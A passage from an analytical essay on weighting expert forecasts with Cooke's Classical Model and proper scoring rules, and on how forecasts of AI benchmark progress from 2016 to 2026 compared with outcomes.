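The most thorough test is by Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014), who tried every possible division of the questions into training and test sets in 62 studies. Ten questions can be divided in 1,022 ways. Colson and Cooke report that performance weights did better on average than equal weights in 45 of the 62 studies. The outcome was also closer to the performance-weighted median than to the equal-weighted one in 74% of 75 million predictions. These predictions reuse the same few hundred experts and questions, so they are weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be. To keep the calculation manageable,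 the researchers split some large studies into parts that shared the same experts. Colson and Cooke exclude these, along with studies that are also in their own sample, and find that performance weights did better in 31 of the remaining 40.

Their sample has 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. They mainly compare the methods using 80% of the questions for training, so that the weights resemble those an organiser would use. For a study with ten questions, this means training on eight, testing on two, and averaging over all 45 ways of choosing the two. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would have a probability of about 0.001 if the methods were equally good.

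Performance weights had a much smaller advantage over equal weights out-of-sample than in-sample. The product of accuracy and information was on average 3.36 times as high with performance weights as with equal weights in-sample, but only 1.44 times as high out-of-sample. The out-of-sample ratio ranged from 0.44 to about 7.5 across studies.

On new questions, the performance-weighted forecasts had only about 75% of the statistical accuracy of the equal-weighted ones, but about twice the informativeness. They scored higher overall because their ranges were narrower, even though those ranges matched the outcomes less well. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the decision. Someone allocating research funds may prefer the narrower ranges, while someone preparing for unexpectedly fast AI progress has reason to care more about the outcomes that fall outside them.

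Colson and Cooke also looked for features of a study that predicted success. The accuracy of the best expert had the strongest relationship with success (a rank correlation of 0.50), while the numbers of experts and questions had little or none. Performance weights can only help much if at least one expert on the panel is accurate.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020) extends the post-2006 data to 530 experts and 580 calibration questions, and finds that medians of performance-weighted forecasts are closer to the outcomes than medians of equal-weighted ones. This is useful evidence because the weights don't directly target that distance, whereas the combined score favours a method built to maximise it.

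Cooke developed the model and took part in most of this work, so independent replications would be valuable, but they have proved difficult. Colson and Cooke found that Lin and Cheng's scores differ substantially from those the model's standard software produces. They also had to correct small errors in Eggstaff and colleagues' code before its results matched the software's.

All these tests also draw the training and test questions from the same set, so they support weighting experts only for questions like those they have already answered. That is not enough evidence for an organiser who wants to weight forecasts of a benchmark score five years away.

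### Whether the weights reward honest answers

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can't improve her expected score by stating anything other than her real beliefs. It is strictly proper if stating anything else makes that score worse. The Brier score is strictly proper, so the earlier forecaster who believed 10% would worsen her expected score by saying zero. According to Calleo, critics including Clemen and Flandoli and colleagues have objected that the Classical Model's accuracy score isn't proper.

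It is easy to construct a case where dishonesty pays. Expert A had no outcomes outside her outer quantiles, so she could have raised her score from 0.55 to 0.68 by giving one deliberately absurd answer, such as 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3% for a benchmark certain to be far higher. An expert who knows only that every score will be between 1% and 99% could go further:

- On four questions, she answers 0.1%, 99% and 99.9%, so the outcome falls between her 5% and 50% quantiles.
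- On another four, she answers 0.1%, 1% and 99.9%, so it falls between her 50% and 95% quantiles.
- On one question she puts all three quantiles below 1%, and on the last she puts all three above 99%.

Her outcomes fall 1, 4, 4, 1 across the four ranges, which gives the maximum accuracy score of 0.83. She puts much of her probability on tiny parts of the scale, so her information score is about 2.5. Multiplying the two scores gives about 2.1, compared with 0.32 for Expert A if A's average information score is 0.58.

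Cooke and Goossens reply that the full weight, including the cut-off, is strictly proper in the long run for average probabilities. Suppose an expert has answered many questions and may then relabel her quantiles, for example by calling her 5% quantiles 10% quantiles. She maximises her expected weight by choosing the labels that match her beliefs. This protects against systematically overstating or understating confidence, but not against an expert who chooses strange answers question by question. An organiser who reads the answers and asks for reasons would catch the crude version above, but would find it harder to challenge one odd answer among ten.

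An alternative is to give each answer a proper score and add up the scores. Colson and Cooke object that the total can fail to reflect the pattern of outcomes. An expert who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads receives the same total after 50 heads and 50 tails as after 100 heads, although the second result is strong evidence that her probabilities were wrong.

The objection is much weaker when the purpose is to compare experts. After 100 heads, a colleague who had said 90% would have an average Brier score of 0.01, against 0.25 for the expert who said 50%. After an even split, the colleague would have 0.41 and the expert would still have 0.25. The better forecaster gets the lower score in both cases. If everyone says 50%, they all get the same score, and there is no reason to weight them differently.

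Colson and Cooke's stronger argument is that many proper scores for quantities depend on the size of the error, and errors in different units, such as bacterial counts and nitrogen concentration, can't sensibly be added. The Classical Model avoids this problem by counting how many outcomes fall in each bin. Benchmark scores are usually percentages, so an organiser who asks only about them has less need to avoid scores based on error size, although five points can mean much more on one benchmark than on another.

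### Weights from proper scores

*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) tested weights of this kind on panels of language models. It used the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a model gave to the correct answer. If S is a model's average score on the calibration questions, its weight is proportional to exp(τS), where the analyst chooses τ. A larger τ concentrates the weight on the best scorers.

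The choice of τ can matter more than the choice of score. Suppose an organiser divides each benchmark's scale into fixed ranges and asks experts for the probability of each. On all ten questions, one expert gives 30% to the range that contains the result, and another gives 10%. With τ = 1, their weights are 75% and 25%. With τ = 10, which is equivalent to summing the ten logarithmic scores instead of averaging them, the ratio of their weights is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. A proper score gives experts a reason to be honest about each question, but the organiser still has to decide how strongly to favour the expert who scores better.

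Zheng and Zhang set τ to 1. They took questions from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, used 20% of those in each subject to set the weights, and tested the weighted answers on the rest. One panel had three strong models of similar ability, and the other added four more varied ones. These were the results on MMLU-Pro:

| Panel and weights | Correct answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Three similar models, equal weights | 86.0% | 0.225 |
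| Three similar models, logarithmic-score weights | 88.0% | 0.201 |
| Seven varied models, equal weights | 83.8% | 0.277 |
| Seven varied models, logarithmic-score weights | 87.8% | 0.231 |

Weighting helped more when the panel members differed more. On the easier MMLU, the three similar models gained only 0.2 percentage points from it. The best single model in the varied panel answered 88.0% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, slightly more than the weighted panel. The experiment used exam questions with existing answers, and both sets were of the same type, so it is better evidence about weighting in general than about forecasting.

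### How the choice of questions affects the weights

Clemen's other criticism, which Calleo also reports, is that the weights depend heavily on which calibration questions the organiser uses. Suppose the five results above Expert B's 95% quantile all came from fast-rising benchmarks, and the other five, where she did well, came from slower ones. If the organiser had asked ten questions about slower benchmarks and the outcomes had followed the same pattern as those five, they would have fallen 0, 4, 6, 0. Her accuracy score would then be 0.47, close to A's 0.55, and with the same views she would have almost half the weight instead of a thousandth.

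A single question can also change an expert's accuracy score a lot. If one of B's five high outcomes had fallen just below her 95% quantile, her score would have been 0.006, ten times what it was.

Cooke and Goossens recommend checking for this by removing each question in turn and recalculating the pooled forecast. In the office-rent study, 8 of the 16 questions each changed the forecast, when removed, by about as much as the experts differed from one another. The check can reveal weights that depend on a single result, but it can't correct a set of questions that all have the same slant. The organiser should therefore choose the mix of benchmarks before seeing the experts' answers and be able to explain why it suits the target.

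Someone who can change an expert's weight from almost half to 0.1% by choosing different benchmarks has a lot of influence over the forecast, whether or not they mean to use it. This is a concern even though the model's defenders can fairly say that every method of using evidence depends on the evidence. Equal weights avoid the problem only by ignoring how the experts did.

### How many questions are enough

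Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, summarise two opinions on how many questions the Classical Method needs. Clemen thought it probably needs more than ten to perform well. Bolger and Rowe (2015) argued that ten are too few to establish whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 between experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgments. The median number of questions in the 45 studies that Calleo examined was ten.

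If 90% of outcomes fall between an expert's outer quantiles in the long run, the observed share over ten independent questions has a standard deviation of about 9.5 percentage points. Chance alone therefore produces differences of around 10 percentage points between equally good experts.

Luck also affects the weights of perfectly calibrated experts. One whose ten outcomes fall 0, 3, 7, 0 gets an accuracy score of 0.29, roughly half of A's. A calibrated expert has a 4% chance of getting exactly that result, and many other possible results are just as uninformative. Giving A nearly twice that expert's weight on this evidence would be hard to justify.

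Even thirty questions leave many errors undetected. In Calleo's simulations with thirty independent questions, experts scored below 0.05 in 65% of cases when their ranges were only 65% as wide as they should have been, and in 54% when their forecasts were consistently off by half a standard deviation.

The best reply to Bolger and Rowe is that organisers rarely need to detect a difference as small as 0.1. Colson and Cooke cite Bamber and colleagues' finding that, across 33 studies, the best expert's accuracy score was on average 890,000 times the worst expert's. Ten questions can be enough to identify an expert whose ranges repeatedly miss. Good experts also seldom score badly by chance, since only 2.9% of calibrated experts scored below 0.05 in Calleo's simulations with ten independent questions. The assumption of independence matters for AI benchmarks, because one unexpected advance could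 raise several scores at once, and an expert who failed to foresee it would then miss several questions through a single mistake.

Ten questions are therefore better suited to finding very poor forecasters than to ranking good ones. The Classical Model uses the same scores for both, so the difference between 0.55 and 0.29 affects the weights, as does the difference between 0.55 and 0.0006, although only the second is strong evidence that one expert is better.

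### Equal weights and milder weights

Equal weights need no calibration questions, so a poor choice of questions can't bias them. But they assume that past performance doesn't help predict which experts will do better next time. In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) call this the random expert hypothesis, meaning that differences in performance are due to chance rather than lasting properties of the experts. They test it by randomly scrambling expert panels to see how widely scores would spread if the hypothesis were true.

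An organiser can accept that some experts are better and still doubt that one of them should get nearly all the weight. Calleo's simulations compare score-based weights with equal weights for eight experts, some calibrated and others biased or overconfident, who answer 20 calibration questions and then 40 new ones. He evaluates the pooled forecasts with the quantile score, a proper score that penalises each stated quantile by its distance from the outcome, and penalises errors on one side more heavily than errors on the other. When the questions were independent, the full model with its optimised cut-off performed about as well as equal weights. Its error was 5% lower than that of equal weights on a panel where half the experts were miscalibrated, and 1% higher on a panel where most were calibrated. The model concentrated the weight on the equivalent of fewer than one and a half experts.

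Without the cut-off, the same accuracy and information scores spread the weight over the equivalent of three to four and a half experts, and the error was 16% to 17% lower than with equal weights. The cut-off improves the forecast on the questions used to choose it, but in these simulations it removed experts whose judgments would have helped on new questions.

This result depends on how Calleo designed the imaginary panels, and dropping the cut-off removes the long-run guarantee of honesty. Still, an organiser with only a few AI questions has good reason to try weights without the cut-off, or to move the weights partway towards equal weights.

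Experts can also agree on a forecast through discussion. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, they first give individual judgments and then discuss what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing all their evidence. Williams and colleagues compared this method with equal weights and the Classical Model in planning a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. On proper scoring rules, all three methods beat the individual experts, and the discussion method did best. This was one elicitation, so it can't settle which method is better in general, but it shows that a panel's knowledge can be used without scoring each expert separately.

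## How forecasts of AI benchmarks have turned out

Most benchmark forecasts recorded between 2019 and 2022 were too low, a few by a very wide margin. The median forecasts for the end of 2025 were much closer. An organiser who tested experts on the earlier results would have favoured those who expected the fastest progress, but the 2025 results gave little reason to favour them.

### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

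In 2016, the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers about 32 narrow tasks, such as writing a song that reaches the top forty. For each task, the researchers estimated how many years it would be until AI systems had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do it. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of deciding to try.

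Levermore's *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023) checked the median answers six and a half years later. Because of the extra year in the definition, he used the researchers' forecasts for five and a half years. He estimated that these implied about 9 completed tasks, and judged that AI systems had publicly done 10, with a 90% range of 7 to 15. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.19.

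He then shifted all the forecast dates later or earlier. Lengthening the forecast times by a factor of 1.2 gives a score of 0.25, and shortening them by the same factor gives 0.21. A factor of 1.5 in either direction gives 0.26 or 0.27, so the researchers had the overall pace about right. They also had some idea of the order in which tasks would be achieved, since randomly swapping the forecasts between tasks raised the score to 0.31. Still, someone who knew only that 10 of the 32 tasks would succeed could have given each a 31% chance and scored 0.21, not much worse than the researchers.

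The wording of the questions greatly affected the forecasts. Researchers asked when there would be an even chance of an AI top-forty hit gave a median of 10 years, while those asked for the probability of one within 10 years gave a median of 27.5%. Levermore scored only the first type of answer. He also had to decide for himself which tasks AI systems had done, and he often rounded the forecasts down, which he thinks made them look slightly worse than they were.

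An organiser reading these results in early 2023 would have seen no reason to correct the researchers' forecasts for excessive caution. But this depends on the mix of tasks. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in text generation and coding, and slower in game playing and robotics, so they would have looked too cautious on language tasks alone. The organiser also couldn't have used the results to tell which researchers to trust, because Levermore scored the group's medians, not individual answers.

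### Metaculus forecasts from 2019 onwards

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting platform Metaculus in 2019, with horizons from six months to more than six years. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored the platform's combined forecasts on the 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023.

These forecasts showed no overall bias because opposite errors cancelled out. The forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of AI papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies, although chance could explain that error. More optimistic forecasters would therefore have tended to score better on the benchmark questions and worse on the questions about computing and publications. An organiser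 who pooled all 69 questions could have ended up giving optimists and pessimists similar weights, even if the target question was about a benchmark.

Some of the errors had causes that may not recur. Prieto attributed the largest errors in the computing forecasts to a temporary jump in the price of graphics chips, which he thought was caused by supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. He was about 80% confident that the platform really had underestimated benchmark progress, but he didn't assume it would continue to, because forecasters might have learned from the experience, as he had.

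The forecasts were also not very accurate. Their average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the platform. The score measures how much more probability density a forecast gave the actual outcome than a flat distribution would have. On the base-2 scale that Prieto describes, a score of 0.701 means about 1.6 times as much, and 2.17 means about 4.5 times. Peter Mühlbacher, who worked for Metaculus, replied that the comparison was somewhat unfair because many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on the site.

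Metaculus published a review of 152 resolved AI questions after critics described its yes-or-no forecasts as close to chance. The review compares two ways of combining forecasts. The Community Prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The Metaculus Prediction also weights users by their past performance, then pushes the result towards greater confidence. For numerical questions, the review uses the continuous ranked probability score, which averages the Brier scores a forecast would get on every question of the form "will the answer be below x?" Lower is better for both scores.

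| Forecast | 64 yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | 88 numerical questions (continuous ranked probability score) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Always 50%, or a flat distribution | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The version that uses past performance did better on the yes-or-no questions and slightly worse on the numerical ones. These differences are hard to attribute to the weights because the extra confidence also affects the scores.

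Metaculus forecasts on 64 questions had a Brier score of 0.207, well below the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always saying 50% (lower scores are better). In Metaculus's simulation, a perfectly calibrated crowd making the same forecasts would have scored worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time. But always saying 50% is an easy standard to beat, because a forecaster can do better by knowing only how often questions resolve Yes. If three in ten of these had, for example, giving 30% every time would have scored 0.21.

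### The contests on MATH and MMLU

Neither of these reviews shows how far off the forecasts for particular benchmarks were. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley whose research group had created the mathematics benchmark MATH, set up a contest in August 2021 that does. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave probability distributions for the best scores on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reported the first results:

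| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version (images altered to mislead the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The record on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. The MATH and MMLU outcomes both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Progress was slower than forecast only on the adversarial images.

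The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the average payout was about $20 per question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution they could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought that without this limit his 90% interval might have included the MMLU result, but the MATH result would very likely still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 for a separate forecast with no such limit. AI's June 2022 score on MATH was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

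The MATH result was partly an accident of timing. Google announced that its model Minerva had raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the question resolved. Had the announcement come a day later, the outcome would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. An expert who had forecast 8% would then have beaten one who had forecast 20%, even though the delay would not have changed what either knew about AI progress.

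In July 2022, soon after seeing these results, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The outcomes were 69.6% on MATH, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 66th. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) judges that the Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did and the Hypermind forecasters did worst. The Hypermind forecasters' range included the MATH result, but they again missed MMLU badly. Their median for MMLU in July 2022 was 72.5%, even though Steinhardt had calculated that combining two published methods would already give 74.2%.

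Steinhardt had written down his reasons in advance, so he could also check his reasoning, which a score based only on outcomes doesn't measure. For MATH, he had found it easy to imagine a gain of 14 percentage points from better prompts, more training on mathematics and better ways of choosing among a model's answers. The actual gain was about 19 points. He thinks most of it came from GPT-4's size and training and from teaching the model to write out its solutions step by step. He had identified most of the sources of improvement but forgotten that newer models would also train on more data.

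In 2022, Steinhardt thought that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than the Hypermind forecasters, but a year later he ranked AI experts above generalist superforecasters. He suggests that his earlier view came from informal conversations, whereas the experts in the second comparison had made careful forecasts with some money at stake. The second comparison was indirect because the experts and superforecasters had forecast scores for 2024, which were not yet known. Steinhardt instead compared their answers with Metaculus' newer forecasts for the same date.

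Inside knowledge was already a problem in these contests. A participant commented under the post that they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The experts and superforecasters in Steinhardt's second comparison came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. The organisers wanted to know, among other things, whether accuracy on short-range questions was related to people's views about human extinction and other long-run risks.

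By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts. The last question asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

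| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. If an organiser treated each group as a single forecaster and based its weight on its total logarithmic score over the four questions, the experts would get about 65 times the superforecasters' weight. This calculation treats the four results as independent evidence, but improvements in the same language models contributed to at least the first three.

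The experts may also have done better partly because they knew more about the current state of AI. According to Steinhardt, the superforecasters' 95% quantile for MATH in 2024 was only 55% in the first stage of the tournament, because they had missed that Minerva had already scored 50.3%. They raised their forecasts later. He notes that the experts may have heard about Minerva in time.

The experts' advantage disappears across the full set of 38 questions. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

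Specialists expected faster technological progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Climate specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the specialists' median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters' was 0.32, while the outcome was 0.01. The AI and climate specialists were largely different people, so the comparison doesn't show that any one expert was lucky on AI. But an organiser who scored only the AI questions could easily mistake optimism about technology for insight.

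Individual forecasters also failed to beat two baseline forecasts, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events and slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. These medians didn't beat the trend forecast, and the evidence that they beat the no-change forecast was weak. On this evidence, an organiser who gave weight only to experts who beat the trend forecast would have struggled to justify giving anyone much weight.

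The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest survey covered a shorter forecast period than most XPT questions. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Most had found it through AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X. Epoch AI describes the respondents as fairly junior, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

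This section introduces two of the five benchmarks. RE-Bench contains seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research. A score of 1 matches a reference solution by human experts. Cybench contains 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions.

| Benchmark | Record in the survey (after o3) | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
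| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

Epoch AI judged the median forecasts "basically right" on RE-Bench and FrontierMath and fairly close on SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, but not on Cybench. At the time, the OSWorld outcome was listed as 66.3%. The organisers later corrected it to 72.6%, which raised the error from about 6 points to nearly 13. The usual summary, that the forecasters were close on four of the five benchmarks, therefore now slightly overstates their accuracy.

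The 80% intervals were about right on average, with 81% of them containing the outcome across the five benchmarks. However, only a minority of respondents gave intervals, and the OSWorld figure probably uses the uncorrected result. The MATH and MMLU results of 2022 could have led an organiser to expect benchmark forecasters to be badly overconfident.

#### What o3 did to the forecasts

OpenAI announced o3 in the middle of the survey, so only some respondents knew about it when they answered. The effect was largest on FrontierMath. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was around 30 points below the eventual outcome before the announcement and around 10 points above it afterwards, which implies medians of roughly 11% and 51%. The combined median of 40% was nearly exact, and much closer to the outcome than either group's median.

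The combined median's near-perfect accuracy depended on how many people answered before and after o3. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports 138 forecasters before o3 and 275 after it. With more early respondents, the combined median would have been too low, and with fewer it would have been too high. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the crowd understood how fast FrontierMath scores would rise.

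A forecaster's overall rank also depends on when they answered. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which expects rapid AI progress, finished 41st of 413 overall but 8th of the 138 who forecast before o3. His colleague Jonas Vollmer finished 10th overall and 8th of the 275 who forecast afterwards. Comparing forecasters within each period is fairer because they had similar information, and by that measure both were among the best.

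#### Faulty starting points

Forecasters also worked from starting figures that were outdated or not comparable with the outcome. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), who ran the survey, explain in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they told people the Cybench record was 35%, not knowing that the US AI Safety Institute had measured a score of 45% for OpenAI's o1. If forecasters had added the same 27 points to 45%, their median would have been 72% and their error half as large.

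On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, forecasters who started from o3's 71.7% started too high. That score counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, but Binksmith and colleagues accept only single attempts. By their rules, the record rose from 55% to only 62% in December 2024. This may have contributed to the median forecast being 7 points too high. Some forecasters had argued that scores usually approach the ceiling quickly once they begin to climb.

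FrontierMath had a similar mismatch. The 24% for o3 came from OpenAI's own evaluation, but the organisers settled the question with tests by Epoch AI, whose highest score for o3 was about 18.7%. This probably explains why Murphy and colleagues gave 19% as the record in mid-2025. On Epoch AI's tests alone, the score rose by 22 points after o3, whereas the figures in the survey suggest a rise of 17.

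#### Short and long timelines

People who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI found average scores of −0.014 for the first group and +0.059 for the second, on a scale where higher is better and individual scores ran from around −6 to 2. A difference at least this large would arise by chance 39% of the time if the groups were equally accurate. The 2025 results therefore provide almost no basis for choosing between the two groups.

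The AI Futures Project's staff did well on Cybench, where they expected fast progress, but lost points on other benchmarks by expecting too much. Relative to other forecasters, Vollmer's worst result was on SWE-bench Verified and Kokotajlo's was on RE-Bench.

#### The questions that weren't about benchmarks

The same people did much worse on some other questions. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the outcome was $30.4 billion, and only 57.7% of their 80% intervals contained it. The survey had given them a faulty starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an August 2024 number for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The forecasters also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only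 about 0.6% did.

Forecasters also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its published ratings of its models' dangerous capabilities. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity and 65% for model autonomy, and both ratings rose. They gave 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave that question unresolved because OpenAI had changed its rating system, but Epoch AI's later review lists the outcome as Yes. A forecaster who said 30% gets a Brier score of 0.49 if the answer is Yes, but no score if the question is left unresolved.

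### Forecasts that 2026 has begun to settle

At least one expert panel was still too cautious at the end of 2025, when forecasters could have learned from the XPT's errors. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Murphy and colleagues describe, between 20 November and 20 December that year. On the hardest problems in the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

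The error was large, but the benchmark is also very coarse. A reader noted under the institute's post that the hard set had 15 problems. A score of 14% therefore means about two solved problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Before that, the four best models had each solved only one problem, but together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 thus added two problems to those that some AI system could already solve, a smaller advance than the increase from one to five suggests.

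The panel's members disagreed strongly. The median expert expected 33% by 2030, while the quarter of superforecasters with the highest forecasts expected at least 60%. Across all LEAP questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. When forecasters disagree this much, giving some of them more weight can change the combined forecast a lot. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify the panellists who were most accurate on questions like this one and see what they believe about other topics.

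Individual forecasters are beginning to check their predictions for 2026. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey for 2025, published new forecasts on her blog in mid-January 2026, including one for AI systems' time horizon on software tasks. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by early March this forecast already seemed clearly too conservative. A prediction that AI systems wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal also seemed to have failed, but the result was more ambiguous on closer inspection.

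A successor to the AI Digest survey again covered benchmarks, revenue and public opinion. It closed on 25 January 2026, but its questions resolve at the end of the year. LEAP has also added questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey in which panellists forecast METR's time horizons and updated answers they first gave in the summer of 2025.

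### Why the year of the test matters

An expert who always expected twice the median forecaster's gain would have forecast 18.5% on MATH in Steinhardt's first contest, instead of 12.7%, and come closer to the outcome of 50.3%. In the AI Digest survey, starting from the records before o3, she would have forecast 78% on FrontierMath, about 96% on OSWorld and the maximum of 100% on SWE-bench Verified. She would have been further from the outcome than the median on four of the five benchmarks and closer only on Cybench. The 2022 result would have raised the weight given to her forecasts and the 2025 results would have lowered it, even though she forecast the same way both times.

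It is unclear whether forecasters had learned from their earlier mistakes by 2025, though Prieto thought in 2023 that they already had to some extent. The AI Digest respondents were a different group from earlier forecasters, largely people who followed AI closely and expected it to advance quickly. LEAP's experts still underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro a year later. On FrontierMath, the AI Digest median was accurate only because it combined one group's forecasts, which were far too low, with another's, which were too high. To separate learning from a change in who took part, researchers would need the same people to forecast similar benchmarks over several years.

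## Why a steady trend makes the questions weak evidence

A forecast that misses by four points may be excellent or poor, depending on how hard the question was. When AI progress follows a steady trend, an expert can forecast many benchmark scores well by extending last year's results. The answers to every question in the set may also depend on that same trend, in which case twenty correct forecasts provide little more evidence than one.

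### Skill scores

A baseline forecast is one that anyone could make by a mechanical rule. The skill score compares the expert with it:

skill = 1 − (expert's average loss) / (baseline's average loss)

The loss can be any score for which lower is better, such as the Brier score or the distance between the expert's median and the outcome. A perfect forecaster gets 1, a forecaster who matches the baseline gets 0, and a forecaster who does worse than the baseline gets a negative number.

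The simplest baseline is no change. A continued trend is harder to beat, but percentages can't rise past 100%, so forecasters usually extend the trend on the log-odds scale. A score of p has odds of p/(1 − p), and log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. A straight line on this scale means the odds grow by the same factor each year. The score itself then follows an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0% and 100%.

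Suppose the frontier score on a benchmark was 20% at the end of 2023 and 40% at the end of 2024. Expressed as odds, the score rose from 1/4 to 2/3, a factor of 8/3. Another year at that rate gives odds of 16/9, or a score of 64%, at the end of 2025. An expert forecasts 62% for that date, and the actual score is 66%.

| Forecast | Value | Error | Expert's skill against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 62% | 4 points | |
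| No change | 40% | 26 points | 0.85 |
| Log-odds trend | 64% | 2 points | −1 |

The expert looks very good against the first baseline but loses to the second, which is a one-line calculation. A real organiser would fit the trend line to all the records available on the as-of date, because a trend based on two points is unreliable. She should also average the losses over many questions before taking the ratio, because on a single question the baseline can be almost exactly right by luck, which makes the ratio enormous.

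The skill score doesn't change how experts rank if they all answered the same questions, because it divides all their losses by the same number. It shows whether the best of them predicted better than the trend, but an expert who copied the trend keeps the same rank. Every expert may also fail to beat the trend. Individual participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament failed to beat either of these simple rules.

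### Statistical forecasts as baselines

Researchers have built more careful baselines and checked them by backtesting, which means fitting a method to data from before some date and comparing its forecasts with later results. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier efforts. Owen (2024) related scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, to the computing power used in training, and could predict the average over many tasks but not the results on individual ones. Ruan and colleagues (2024) found that one combined measure accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores. Most of this work predicted how a typical model would perform, but questions about frontier scores require a forecast of the best model's performance.

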